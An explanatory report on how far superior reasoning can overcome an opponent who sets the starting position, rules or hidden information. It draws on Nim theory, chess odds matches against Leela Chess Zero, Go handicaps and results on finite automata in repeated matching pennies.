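# Whether better reasoning wins when an opponent controls the environment, the rules or the starting position

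## What it means to reason better and what it means to control the game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Most game theorists take the game as given and study how to play it. A different question arises when one player has helped shape the game itself. For example, a weak chess player facing an opponent who reasons much better might be allowed to remove the opponent's queen before play begins, decide who moves first, hide part of the position, or write the rule for how the game ends.

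In this report, the *reasoner* is the player who is better at predicting, planning or computing, whether a person or an AI system. The *setter* is the player who fixes some of the conditions of play: the position, the rules, the information or the environment.

### Games, strategies and values

A strategy is a plan that specifies a player's action in every situation that could arise. For example, "always play rock" is a strategy for rock-paper-scissors. A payoff is the number a player receives at the end of the game, such as 1 for a win at chess, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, as when two people bet a pound on a coin toss.

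A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. For example, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper". A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities, such as rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. The value of a zero-sum game is the average result each side can guarantee itself however well the other plays. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero because a player who mixes the three actions equally breaks even on average against anyone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value if the players can use mixed strategies.

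The value of a game limits how much better reasoning can earn against an opponent who plays optimally. In rock-paper-scissors, a supercomputer will earn nothing on average against someone who picks each move at random with equal probability, however long it computes.

### A game that arithmetic settles

Nim shows the power of a starting position more clearly than chess does, because anyone can work out the whole game with a pencil. Two players take turns removing counters from several piles. On each turn, a player chooses one pile and takes one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

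*Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (Bouton, 1901) gave the full solution. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, lining up the numbers so that the units, twos and fours each form a column. If every column holds an even number of 1s, the position is what Bouton called a safe combination. A player who leaves the opponent a safe combination and makes no later mistake will win. Mathematicians now add the columns without carrying and call the result the nim-sum, which is zero exactly when the position is safe.

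Piles of 1, 2 and 3 counters are 001, 010 and 011 in binary. The units column has two 1s, the twos column has two and the fours column has none, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move is in a losing position. There are few enough counters to check every line of play. The first player has six legal moves, and each has exactly one winning reply.

| First player takes | Piles left | Winning reply | Piles after the reply | Legal replies in all |
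|---|---|---|---|---|
| the pile of 1 | 2, 3 | one from the 3 | 2, 2 | 5 |
| one from the 2 | 1, 1, 3 | the whole 3 | 1, 1 | 5 |
| the whole 2 | 1, 3 | two from the 3 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| one from the 3 | 1, 2, 2 | the pile of 1 | 2, 2 | 5 |
| two from the 3 | 1, 2, 1 | the whole 2 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| the whole 3 | 1, 2 | one from the 2 | 1, 1 | 3 |

Every line of play leads to two equal piles with the first player to move. The second player then copies each move in the other pile and takes the last counter.

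Adding one counter to the largest pile gives piles of 1, 2 and 4, which are 001, 010 and 100 in binary. Each column has a single 1, so the nim-sum is 111, or seven. The first player can now win, but only by taking one counter from the pile of four, leaving the opponent with 1, 2 and 3. The other six legal moves all lose.

The general proof has two steps. First, no move leads from one safe combination to another, because a move changes exactly one pile, which changes at least one binary digit and makes at least one column odd. Second, a player can always move from an unsafe position to a safe one. The player finds the leftmost odd column, chooses a pile with a 1 in that column, changes the 1 to a 0, and sets the digits to its right so that every column is even. The new number is smaller than the old one, so the move is legal. A player who once leaves the opponent a safe combination can therefore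 do so on every later turn, and the piles must eventually run out.

Bouton also worked out how often the opening piles favour each side. Three piles of 1 to 15 counters can form 680 possible sets, and only 35 of them are safe. A setter who understands the theory can always win by choosing the piles, or by deciding who goes first after seeing them. A setter who doesn't know the theory, puts down a set at random and lets the opponent begin gives the opponent a winning position in 645 of the 680 cases.

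Nim cannot end in a draw. The general result for games that can is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. It covers two-player games of perfect information, meaning that the players alternate, both see everything that has happened, and chance plays no part. In every such game that must end after finitely many moves, each position is either a forced win for one of the players or a position in which both can force at least a draw.

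The usual proof works backwards from the final positions, which are labelled by their results. Each earlier position is a win for the player to move if that player can reach a position already labelled as their win, a draw if they can reach a draw but not a win, and a loss otherwise. The labelling continues back to the starting position. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, point out that Zermelo did not argue this way. He wanted to define a winning position mathematically and to bound how many moves the win could take. The three-way statement came from László Kalmár some fifteen years later. Schwalbe and Walker also correct a textbook claim that the first mover can always avoid losing. The theorem does not guarantee this, and the game 1, 2, 3 is a counterexample.

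### Perfect play and actual play

Zermelo's theorem concerns what a position allows. It leaves open whether the people at the table will find the moves. In a game of this kind every position has a value, and a player's own move can preserve that value or lower it, but never raise it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which studies the mistakes of human chess players, defines an error in just these terms: a move that worsens the value of the position for the player who makes it. Add up the changes over a whole game and they give an identity:

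*final result = value of the starting position + the opponent's errors − one's own errors*

If a win at Nim counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a player who must move first from heaps of 1, 2 and 3 starts at −1 and stays there unless the opponent makes a mistake. One mistake is worth 2 points to the player, because it turns the loss into a win if the player makes no mistakes afterward.

The setter fixes the starting value. The reasoner's skill affects the two error terms, by avoiding errors and sometimes by making the opponent's errors more likely. Better reasoning therefore helps only when the opponent errs or the setter has left a good option open. It does not help against a setter who chose Nim heaps of 1, 2 and 3 and knows Bouton's rule. When players choose in secret, results become averages over random choices and errors are harder to assign to single moves, but the value still sets a ceiling.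 A setter can also affect the error terms by picking positions in which the right move is rare or hard to see.

The Nimatron, a one-ton cabinet of relays and lamps that Westinghouse showed at the New York World's Fair in 1940, played Nim against visitors with four rows of up to seven lamps. According to its patent, *Machine to play game of nim* (Condon, Tawney and Derr, 1940), the inventors chose the opening rows so that the visitor, who moved first, could always win with correct play. If the visitor made one wrong move, the machine took over the winning position. The first opening in the patent has rows of 7, 6, 3 and 4 lamps. Calculating the nim-sum shows that three of the twenty legal moves from that position win.

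The visitors started from a winning position, but most of them could not tell which moves would keep it. Rougetet's *Machines Designed to Play Nim Games* reports that the Nimatron played more than 100,000 games and won 90,000. The public probably did worse than those figures suggest, because most of the machine's defeats came against attendants whose job was to show onlookers that a win was possible, according to the reference site daviddarling.info. The Nimatron's advantage was its reasoning, which was not deep. It applied a short rule, and a visitor who knew the same rule would have won every time.

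Nobody can do this calculation exactly for most chess positions, because neither people nor chess programs can determine their true value. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* avoids this problem by using tablebases, which store the exact value of every position with only a few pieces left. Anyone measuring errors in a full game has to rely on a strong program's estimates.

Skill can also depend on where the game starts. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an agent to play Nim in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. They distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard opening, often by steering into positions it knows. An expert finds the best move in any position that can arise. They compare a champion to a fighter who excels on the savanna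 but is hopeless in the jungle, and who wins every bout as long as he can choose the savanna.

One of their Nim boards shows the gap. It has one pile of two counters and a hundred piles of one. An agent that has memorised "remove the pile of two" wins every game from here, because each later turn can only remove a single counter. If the board starts with 99 piles of one instead, the memorised move loses, and the agent must take one counter from the pile of two. The agent could win the original game without learning to count, so a setter who can change the opening by one counter beats it.

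In the training runs, the part of the agent that judges who is winning was about 90% accurate with five piles, a little over 60% with six, and barely better than chance with seven. These results may not hold for learning machines in general, because the networks were small, and Riis's follow-up page, Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, describes a model that also sees the previous position and can then learn the move that restores a zero nim-sum. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), the strongest language models played two small games, tic-tac-toe and Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, almost perfectly.

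In the same paper, a weaker model, GPT-OSS 120B, drew 80 games of tic-tac-toe and failed in 8 against a perfect opponent, but drew only 68 and failed in 23 against an imperfect one. The paper's tentative explanation is that the imperfect opponent strayed into positions that are rare in training data. If that is right, an opponent's bad move can hurt a model's play simply by leading to an unfamiliar position, so a setter can benefit without playing well.

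### What a setter can control

Nim can illustrate most forms of control. Choosing to start with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 rather than 1, 2 and 4 is control of the starting position, and so is handicap chess, where the stronger player begins without a piece. Deciding who goes first is control of the order of moves. In Nim, a player would rather go second from a safe combination and first from any other. In other games, going first means committing to a strategy that the other player can see and cannot undo.

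In Nim, an opponent can control information simply by hiding a pile. A player who can't see the third pile cannot tell 1, 2, 3 from 1, 2, 4, although the player to move loses the first position and wins the second with best play. Zhou and Riis observe that in chess and Go, a partly visible board usually still gives some indication of who stands better. An opponent who hides a choice rather than a fact can also randomise it. In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins agree, so the reasoner has no prior fact to work out.

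Control of the rules gives a setter even more power over the result. Bouton also solved the version of Nim in which whoever takes the last counter loses. Correct play is the same as in the usual version, where taking the last counter wins, until the piles are nearly gone. When two piles of one counter each remain, the player to move loses under the usual rule but wins under the reversed one. A setter who could switch the rule at that point would reverse the result of a perfectly played game.

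Two further forms of control hardly arise in Nim. The setter may be able to predict the reasoner, for example by practising against a copy of the same program. The setter may also control the whole environment the reasoner observes, as a web platform does when an AI agent shops on its pages.

Control in all these senses differs from having more resources. A poker player with a large bankroll can outlast a bad run of cards, but the bankroll doesn't let them decide how the game works. A rough test is to have the players swap seats. A bankroll or a fast computer moves with its owner, but the advantage of moving second in Nim with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 passes to whoever takes the second player's seat.

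### What better reasoning can mean

Most people take better reasoning to mean looking further ahead, by following more moves and replies before choosing. More computation often allows a deeper search, but not always. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between two leading chess programs, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding the mate, because its method of selecting moves to examine favored other moves. An older style of search, which rules out moves only when it can prove them irrelevant, would typically find such a mate almost at once. In Nim, the best player doesn't need to search, because the nim-sum gives the answer directly.

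Predicting the opponent is a separate skill, and its value depends on the opponent. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses an average of a quarter of a pound a round to a player who notices and always plays paper. Against an equal mix, prediction earns nothing. It matters most in lost positions, where every move loses against correct replies and the theory of perfect play gives no reason to prefer one. The Nimatron had no model of its visitors. In a lost position it took one lamp from the longest row, then two on the next such turn, then three. Dr. Nim, a plastic toy of the 1960s that played a one-pile version with marbles, released a single marble. Brandeis University's *The Amazing Dr. Nim* describes this as relying on the hope that the human did not know the strategy. Taking one counter is also a sensible habit at 1, 2, 3, because it leaves the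 opponent five legal replies, of which one wins, while taking all three from the largest pile leaves only three. A player who knew the opponent's weaknesses could choose better still.

Finally, accurate inference means drawing the right conclusions about what a player can't see from what they can, as when a bridge player works out the hidden hands from the bidding. Players search and compute from the position as they understand it, so an error of inference carries into everything they calculate from it. Inference is also where a setter who controls the evidence can do the most harm.

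## Starting position: how much skill a handicap is worth

A chess handicap, also called odds, can be anything from a pawn to the queen. It is less decisive than a well-chosen set of heaps at Nim. The weaker player gets a position that perfect play would almost certainly win, but the stronger player can still win if the opponent makes enough mistakes. Because chess players have numerical ratings, researchers can estimate how many rating points a missing piece offsets. No other exchange rate between skill and starting position has been measured better, though the measurements are rougher than they look.

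### The Elo formula and the Jerusalem games

On the Elo scale, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the average score. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))*

A 200-point advantage predicts about 76% of the points and a 400-point advantage about 91%. The formula also runs backwards. A player who scores a fraction *s* of the points has performed as if

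*D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))*

points above the opponents' average rating. Adding D to that average gives a performance rating.

On 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at the Jerusalem Club to play online against versions of Leela Chess Zero that start with pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, a "classical" time limit common in serious tournaments. Leela played at blitz speed, which allows only a few minutes for the whole game, and ran on a home computer that handled up to twelve games at once. The humans earned prize money for wins and draws.

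Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31. Its opponents' average rating with FIDE, the international chess federation, was 2166. The formula adds 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or about 155 rating points, to that average, giving Leela a performance rating of 2321.

The 2321 rating is based on only 31 games, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 2220 to 2460 if the games are independent. It may be too low, because twelve of the seventeen players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their official ratings. Leela's performance rating was also higher against better players, reaching 2417 in 17 games against opponents with master titles. According to the project, this is because Leela is set up to play every opponent as if they were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening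 goes badly, it often allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players accept but stronger ones decline.

The most useful single number is the break-even rating, the rating of an opponent who would score 50% against the handicapped engine. The Leela Chess Zero report estimates that, at classical time limits, this is about 2400 when Leela plays without a rook, the level of an International Master, and about 2600 when it plays without a knight, the level of a strong grandmaster. The Jerusalem games provide little evidence for the knight figure, since Leela played only two at knight odds and won both. With two knights missing, it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of only 1743. The report suggests that the true figure is nearer 2000, because three of those five games were against juniors.

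All these estimates come from people who work on the bots. The report's author ran the bots in Jerusalem. Most of the match results below come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who provides hardware for the odds bots, chooses their networks and tunes their settings. Anyone can check the scores, since the games are public on the chess site Lichess, but the break-even ratings are a contributor's judgement.

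A handicap's value in rating points is the engine's rating in even games minus the break-even rating. Nobody can measure the even-game rating against people any more, because people hardly ever take a point from a top engine. The blogger titotal gives an estimate of 3549 for Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* If Leela's rating is close to that, starting without a rook lowers it by about 1,150 points, and starting without a knight lowers it by about 950.

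The same piece is worth much less among weaker players. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman puts a knight at around a thousand points when the player receiving it is about International Master strength, and then works down the scale:

| Player giving a knight | Opponent who would break even | Worth of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
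| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

He guesses that an extra piece at the start is worth 50 points between average eight-year-olds. Beginners lose pieces by accident all the time, so the advantage soon makes little difference.

### Matches with grandmasters

Several grandmasters have played matches in which Leela gave them odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the final scores of the matches with David Navara and Awonder Liang. Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman's report on the Benjamin match in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The Nakamura scores come from Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). In the table, "3+2" means three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move.

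| Human player | Date | Leela lacks | Time limit | Human wins | Draws | Human losses | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | March 2024 | knight | 3+2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4½ of 6 |
| Navara | March 2024 | knight | other games | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2½ of 4 |
| Liang | December 2024 | knight | 3+2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Liang | December 2024 | knight | other games | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2½ of 4 |
| Benjamin | January 2025 | knight | 60+30 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4½ of 8 |
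| Nakamura | May 2025 | knight | 3+2 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 2 of 16 |
| Nakamura | mid-2025 | rook | 3+2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4½ of 14 |

Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, won the only classical match of the set. His score implies that Leela performed at about 2430, well below the 2600 that the project later estimated. He won the first two games. After the first day, the operators raised the number of positions Leela examined per move from 20,000 to 30,000, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement could be coincidence. The program has also changed since, so eight games from January 2025 can't confirm or refute the later estimate.

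Hikaru Nakamura was second in the world when he lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds, a score that The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) also reports. He did better than earlier opponents from the world's top fifty, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. He expected rook odds to make more of a difference than they did. By the Elo formula, Leela's advantage over him was about 340 points without a knight and 130 without a rook, so the larger handicap reduced its advantage by about 210 points more. That is close to the 200-point difference between the project's two classical estimates. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the bot moved to a faster graphics card between the matches, and Nakamura had the first move in eight of the fourteen rook games.

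Beginners learn that a knight is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The Jerusalem report argues that these values suit the endgame. For the start of a game, it values a knight at about 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, using the pawn in front of the king's bishop as the unit. A rook begins in the corner and may do nothing for twenty moves, so a much stronger player who gives up a rook has time to win something back before the opponent's extra rook comes into play.

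In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes a side or the equivalent. The organiser then allowed an extra second per move. More than 400 games later, only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, had finished ahead, winning 20 to 14 after a losing first day. The next best result at that speed was Felix Xie's 25 to 32 loss. With the extra second, Leela performed at about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, over a hundred points lower than without it. The players' experience explains some of that drop, because most had practised at the faster speed before trying the slower one.

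Matches are short, but the odds bots passed a million online games in December 2025. Those games aren't a fair sample, because the players choose their own opponent, handicap and time limit, and decide when to stop. When one enthusiast charted the results of LeelaPieceOdds, a bot that offers many combinations of missing pieces, a single user with more than a thousand games caused a spike in one chart. For the smallest handicaps there were too few highly rated opponents, so the fitted break-even ratings were extrapolations, and the enthusiast thought they were a couple of hundred points too high. The bot also keeps changing, so pooled results mix versions of different strength. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman estimated that one new network gained about a hundred points for several handicaps.

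### How an engine should play a lost position

A standard chess engine picks the move that does best against the strongest replies it can find. This method works very well from an even position, but in a lost one it does little to favor moves that a human would find hard to answer.

Better calculation can lead an engine that is far behind to a worse choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engine can play either a trap or a quiet move. The trap gives it an expected score of 0.8 if the opponent makes the natural reply, but 0.1 if the opponent finds a difficult one. The quiet move gives it 0.2 whatever the reply. A deep search finds the difficult reply, so the engine values the trap at 0.1 and plays the quiet move. But against a person who would choose the natural reply 60% of the time and the difficult one otherwise, the trap is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.52.

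Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which tells the engine to expect a weaker opponent. In 2024 they trained a network specifically for odds games. In the training games, described in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), Leela played a knight down, with contempt switched on, against an engine that imitates strong human play. The network thus learned which positions people tend to misplay. In an unofficial match at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, it beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The best earlier result against grandmasters at comparable odds and speed was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

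The remaining change was to Leela's Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each visit to the tree follows the moves that look best so far for whichever side is to play. As visits accumulate, the search drops the opponent's bad replies and concentrates on the good ones, so the simulated opponent plays better the longer the search runs.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, keeps the imagined opponent fallible. At the engine's own turns the search proceeds as usual. At the opponent's turns it does so only until it has made a fixed number of visits, N. It then freezes the proportions, and from that point it visits each reply *a* with probability

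*P(a) = (visits to a among the first N) / N*

however good or bad the reply turns out to be. In the example above, suppose N is 10 and six of the first ten visits went to the natural reply. The search will go on giving that reply 60% of its visits after ten thousand more, and will value the trap at 0.52. The method is asymmetric because extra computation improves the engine's moves and leaves the opponent's as weak as before.

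Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent, which the paper does not identify:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With the ordinary search, searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 made the results worse. The operators already knew this and had capped the search at around 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. With search-contempt, more computation kept improving the results. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against humans online.

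The method can backfire when the opponent plays better than the model. In one of Joshi's examples, an ordinary game the program played against itself with N set to 5, White had a sound rook move in a balanced position. The program pushed a pawn instead, reaching a position that looks level in a shallow search but badly lost in a deep one.

Players disagree about how much Leela's results at odds depend on human weakness. In the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, one commenter argued that Leela's tricky style would fail against other engines. Kaufman replied that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down nine pieces to eight is better than being down five to four. In the project's tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. Kaufman expected a smaller but still clear advantage against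 traditional engines.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal ran a much-discussed experiment from the other side of the board. titotal estimates their own strength at about 1100 on the FIDE scale, which against Stockfish 14 implies odds of roughly one in 1.3 million in an even game. Stockfish played at the top level offered by Lichess, with a second per move.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by leaving nothing unprotected and trading pieces at every chance. By the textbook values, titotal began with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. Trading off all the bishops and knights makes it 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and leaves Stockfish fewer pieces to use for tricks. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, they split the first four games evenly. At rook odds, titotal played about 20 games before drawing one and another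 30 before winning one. At knight odds, titotal lost every game.

titotal converted these results into equivalent ratings of about 3900 with an extra queen, 3549 with two extra bishops and 2750 with an extra rook. The first two follow from the formula. For the rook, the 2% win rate that titotal gives works out nearer 2870. None of these figures can bear much weight, since titotal played few games and the Elo formula is unreliable for such large gaps, as the essay itself warns.

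Readers objected that Stockfish's developers spend little or no effort preparing it for games that begin without a queen. They argued that no sensible game reaches such a position, so the human plays familiar chess while the engine works outside the conditions it was built for. Others answered that any engine has to evaluate queenless positions during its search, if only to reject the moves that lead to them. titotal gave Stockfish more time to search deeper and still won easily at queen odds. That fits Joshi's finding that ordinary search gains nothing from extra depth when the side using it is far enough behind.

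Leela's record supports the objection. titotal's rating for rapid games on Lichess was 1600, so queenless Stockfish's score of one in ten against him puts the engine at about 1220 on that scale. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the project's queen-odds bot at around 1800 in rapid games in early 2024, when it had contempt settings but no special network. By the end of 2025 the project claimed that a human needed to be close to International Master strength to break even with that bot in blitz. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024), a forum thread, reports that the grandmaster Jorden van Foreest beat Stockfish 2–1 in 2020 with only two extra pawns. With an extra knight against Leela, he drew one game and lost four. His games against Stockfish were slower, which accounts for some of the difference.

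titotal showed that an amateur can beat a vastly stronger general-purpose engine if the handicap is large enough and the amateur knows how to simplify the position. The essay is meant as a comment on conflict between people and advanced AI, which chess may or may not model fairly.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and the weaker player starts a handicap game with extra stones on the board. *Go-Go-Go* (2026) explains that, by convention, the difference between two players' ranks is the number of extra stones that should make the game even. Handicaps can therefore be adjusted more finely in Go than in chess, where removing a piece makes a large difference and also changes the character of the game.

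The steps between handicaps still aren't equal. Nordic Go Dojo values a full stone at about 13 points of territory. A "one-stone" handicap is worth only half that, or 6.5 points, because the weaker player just moves first without giving the usual compensation. A two-stone handicap is worth 19.5 points. Suppose A breaks even when giving B one stone, and B breaks even when giving C one stone. Those two gaps add up to 13 points, but by convention A will give C two stones, which is 6.5 points too many.

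Go programs had the same trouble as chess engines. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that programs in the style of AlphaGo, which choose moves by their estimated chance of winning, play handicap games badly. When that estimate is close to zero for every move, it barely separates good moves from bad ones. SAI's designers trained a program that also considers the margin in points. *SAI* (2019) reports tests on a small 9×9 board, where a few points nearly decided games between well-matched programs but mattered much less between unequal ones. Playing black with a 4-point penalty, the strong versions won less than 2% of games on average against themselves and the best of the weaker versions. Against two weaker opponents, they still won more than 29% as black with penalties of up to 6 points, and more than 70% as white.

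KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, trained partly on handicap games. KataGo's developer explains in the forum thread *KataGo* that it plays more aggressively when it gives stones, to keep the game complicated for a weaker opponent. He was also adding the reverse adjustment, so that KataGo would treat its opponent as stronger and play more cautiously when it receives stones.

### What moves the exchange rate

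Extra time helps the human far more than the engine, which already moves within a second or two. In blitz games against members of the world's top fifty, whose ratings averaged 2714, Leela without a rook won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance of about 2909. Its performance in the classical games in Jerusalem was 2321, nearly 600 points lower. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better at classical speed than at blitz, and the Jerusalem report concludes that odds widen the difference. Some of the gap may come from the opponents, who were elite grandmasters in the blitz games and mostly juniors and club masters in the classical ones.

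Liang's match avoids that problem because it has the same player at different speeds. He scored 2 points in 10 games at 3+2 and 2½ in the other 4, which Marcogio9 (2024), in *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang*, had announced would be played at 10 minutes plus 5 seconds. By the formula, that is a swing of about 330 rating points. Kaufman guessed that this slower limit would also make a balanced match for Nakamura at knight odds, which would require a swing of 338. Liang's result suggests that such a swing may be possible, though he played only four games at the slower limit, and a commenter in Kaufman's thread thought it far too much for anyone. At one minute a game with no extra seconds, even a queen isn't enough. Players with Lichess ratings over 3000 won 58 such games against the queen-odds bot, drew 50 and lost 338. Kaufman says that the best of them need one extra second per move, or two minutes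 instead of one, to come out ahead.

The more complex the position, the more chances the human has to go wrong. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's automatic analysis, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. The five human winners simplified into winning endgames. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela often played for blocked positions in which the human could make progress only by giving material back, and its losses took more than 70 moves on average. Unfamiliar openings help the engine too. The project adds about 100 points to its break-even estimates for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless.

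How the engine models its opponent may matter as much as the time control. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and received the same knight odds. At 3+2, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 against a regular network with contempt, and nine months later Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the network trained for odds. The gap between these results is about 430 rating points, based on sixteen games. The project attributes most of the engine's improvement to the new network.

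Exact knowledge of how one opponent plays can outweigh that opponent's general skill and a handicap combined. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to trick strong Go programs into losing a large ring of stones that they misjudge as safe. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 even games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on a popular Go server. He then gave it handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones and won each time. In the nine-stone game, the bot missed an easy chance to save its stones or capture the human's key ones.

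## Hidden choices: how much more complex the stronger reasoner must be

Both players can see a handicap in chess or Go. A setter can also keep the position even but hide a choice, as in matching pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The reasoner wins a pound if the coins match, and the setter wins a pound if they differ.

Suppose the setter tosses the coin instead of choosing a side, and the reasoner plays heads with probability *q*. The coins match with probability ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is ½ for every *q*. The reasoner therefore breaks even on average, as any player does against an opponent who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Game theorists call the setter's play unexploitable. However, the setter also only breaks even against a reasoner who always plays heads, whom it could beat every time by choosing the right side.

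A reasoner who knew each choice in advance would win every round, so keeping the choices secret is worth up to a pound a round to the setter. A setter who chooses by tossing a perfect coin gets that full benefit. Without a perfect coin, the benefit depends on how much the reasoner can remember and compute.

### Machines that cannot toss coins

Some players have to follow a fixed rule once play begins. Game theorists model such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a move, and the next state depends on the current one and the opponent's last move. A two-state machine for matching pennies might play heads in one state and tails in the other, staying in the same state after a win and switching after a loss.

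These machines do not randomise during play. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the theory of zero-sum games becomes trivial if they can. In matching pennies, for example, a one-state machine that flips a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent. But the setter can still pick the machine itself at random before play starts and keep the choice secret.

*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) gives two reasons to take this setup seriously. The person who designs a strategy may be far more capable than the agent who carries it out, as when a firm trains a salesperson. And a player who meets strangers doesn't know which rule each of them follows, so even simple opponents are unpredictable at first.

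If the setter's machine has *n* states and the reasoner's has *m*, there are only *n* × *m* combinations, so some combination must recur, and the play then repeats forever. Each side therefore has a well-defined long-run average result per round.

### Ben-Porath's theorem

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger the reasoner's machine must be to profit from the setter's limits. Let the reasoner's machine have *m*(*n*) states, at least as many as the setter's *n*, and let both players choose their machines at random and in secret. If

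*ln m(n) / n → 0 as n grows,*

then the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. In matching pennies, the reasoner's profit per round shrinks to nothing. A machine with *n*² states meets the condition, and so does one with *n*¹⁰⁰. A machine with 2ⁿ states does not, because ln(2ⁿ)/*n* stays at about 0.69 however large *n* becomes.

Before play, the setter tosses a coin *n* times and writes the results around a ring of *n* states. The setter then goes round the ring repeatedly, ignoring everything the opponent does. An opponent with enough memory would record the first lap and win every round from the second lap onward. But a machine that can record any sequence of *n* tosses needs 2ⁿ states, one for each possible sequence.

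The proof makes this precise by looking at one lap at a time. Fix the state in which the reasoner's machine begins the lap. Each of its guesses can then depend only on the tosses it has seen during that lap, so each is right with probability ½. The number of right guesses behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses, and by a standard bound the chance that it exceeds a fraction ½ + *d* of the lap is at most e^(−2*d*²*n*). In later laps the starting state carries whatever the machine remembers about the tosses. There are only *m* such states, so the chance that even one of them does this well is at most

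*m × e^(−2d²n)*

If the setter has 1,000 states and the reasoner has a million, the chance that the reasoner ever wins more than 60% of the rounds in a lap is at most about 0.2%. With 40 states against 1,600, the same formula gives a number above 700, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The theorem describes what happens as machines grow, so it gives no guarantee for small ones.

The result does not depend much on how one measures complexity. Ben-Porath extends it to a broad class of other measures, and reports that Ehud Lehrer found a similar result for players who can only look back a fixed number of rounds. All these measures count only the work of carrying out a strategy, not the work of finding it.

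Sometimes the setter does not need secrecy. Neyman shows that if the setter's machine is much larger than the opponent's, with *m* log *m* small compared with *n*, some fixed sequence of *n* moves limits every *m*-state opponent to roughly the value of the game. Even if the builder of the opposing machine knows the whole sequence, they gain almost nothing, because the machine is too small to store it.

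### The price of winning almost every round

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studies matching pennies, also called odds and evens. The reasoner's task is harder here because one fixed machine must win all but finitely many rounds against every machine in a given class. The number of states the machine needs depends on what the setter hides.

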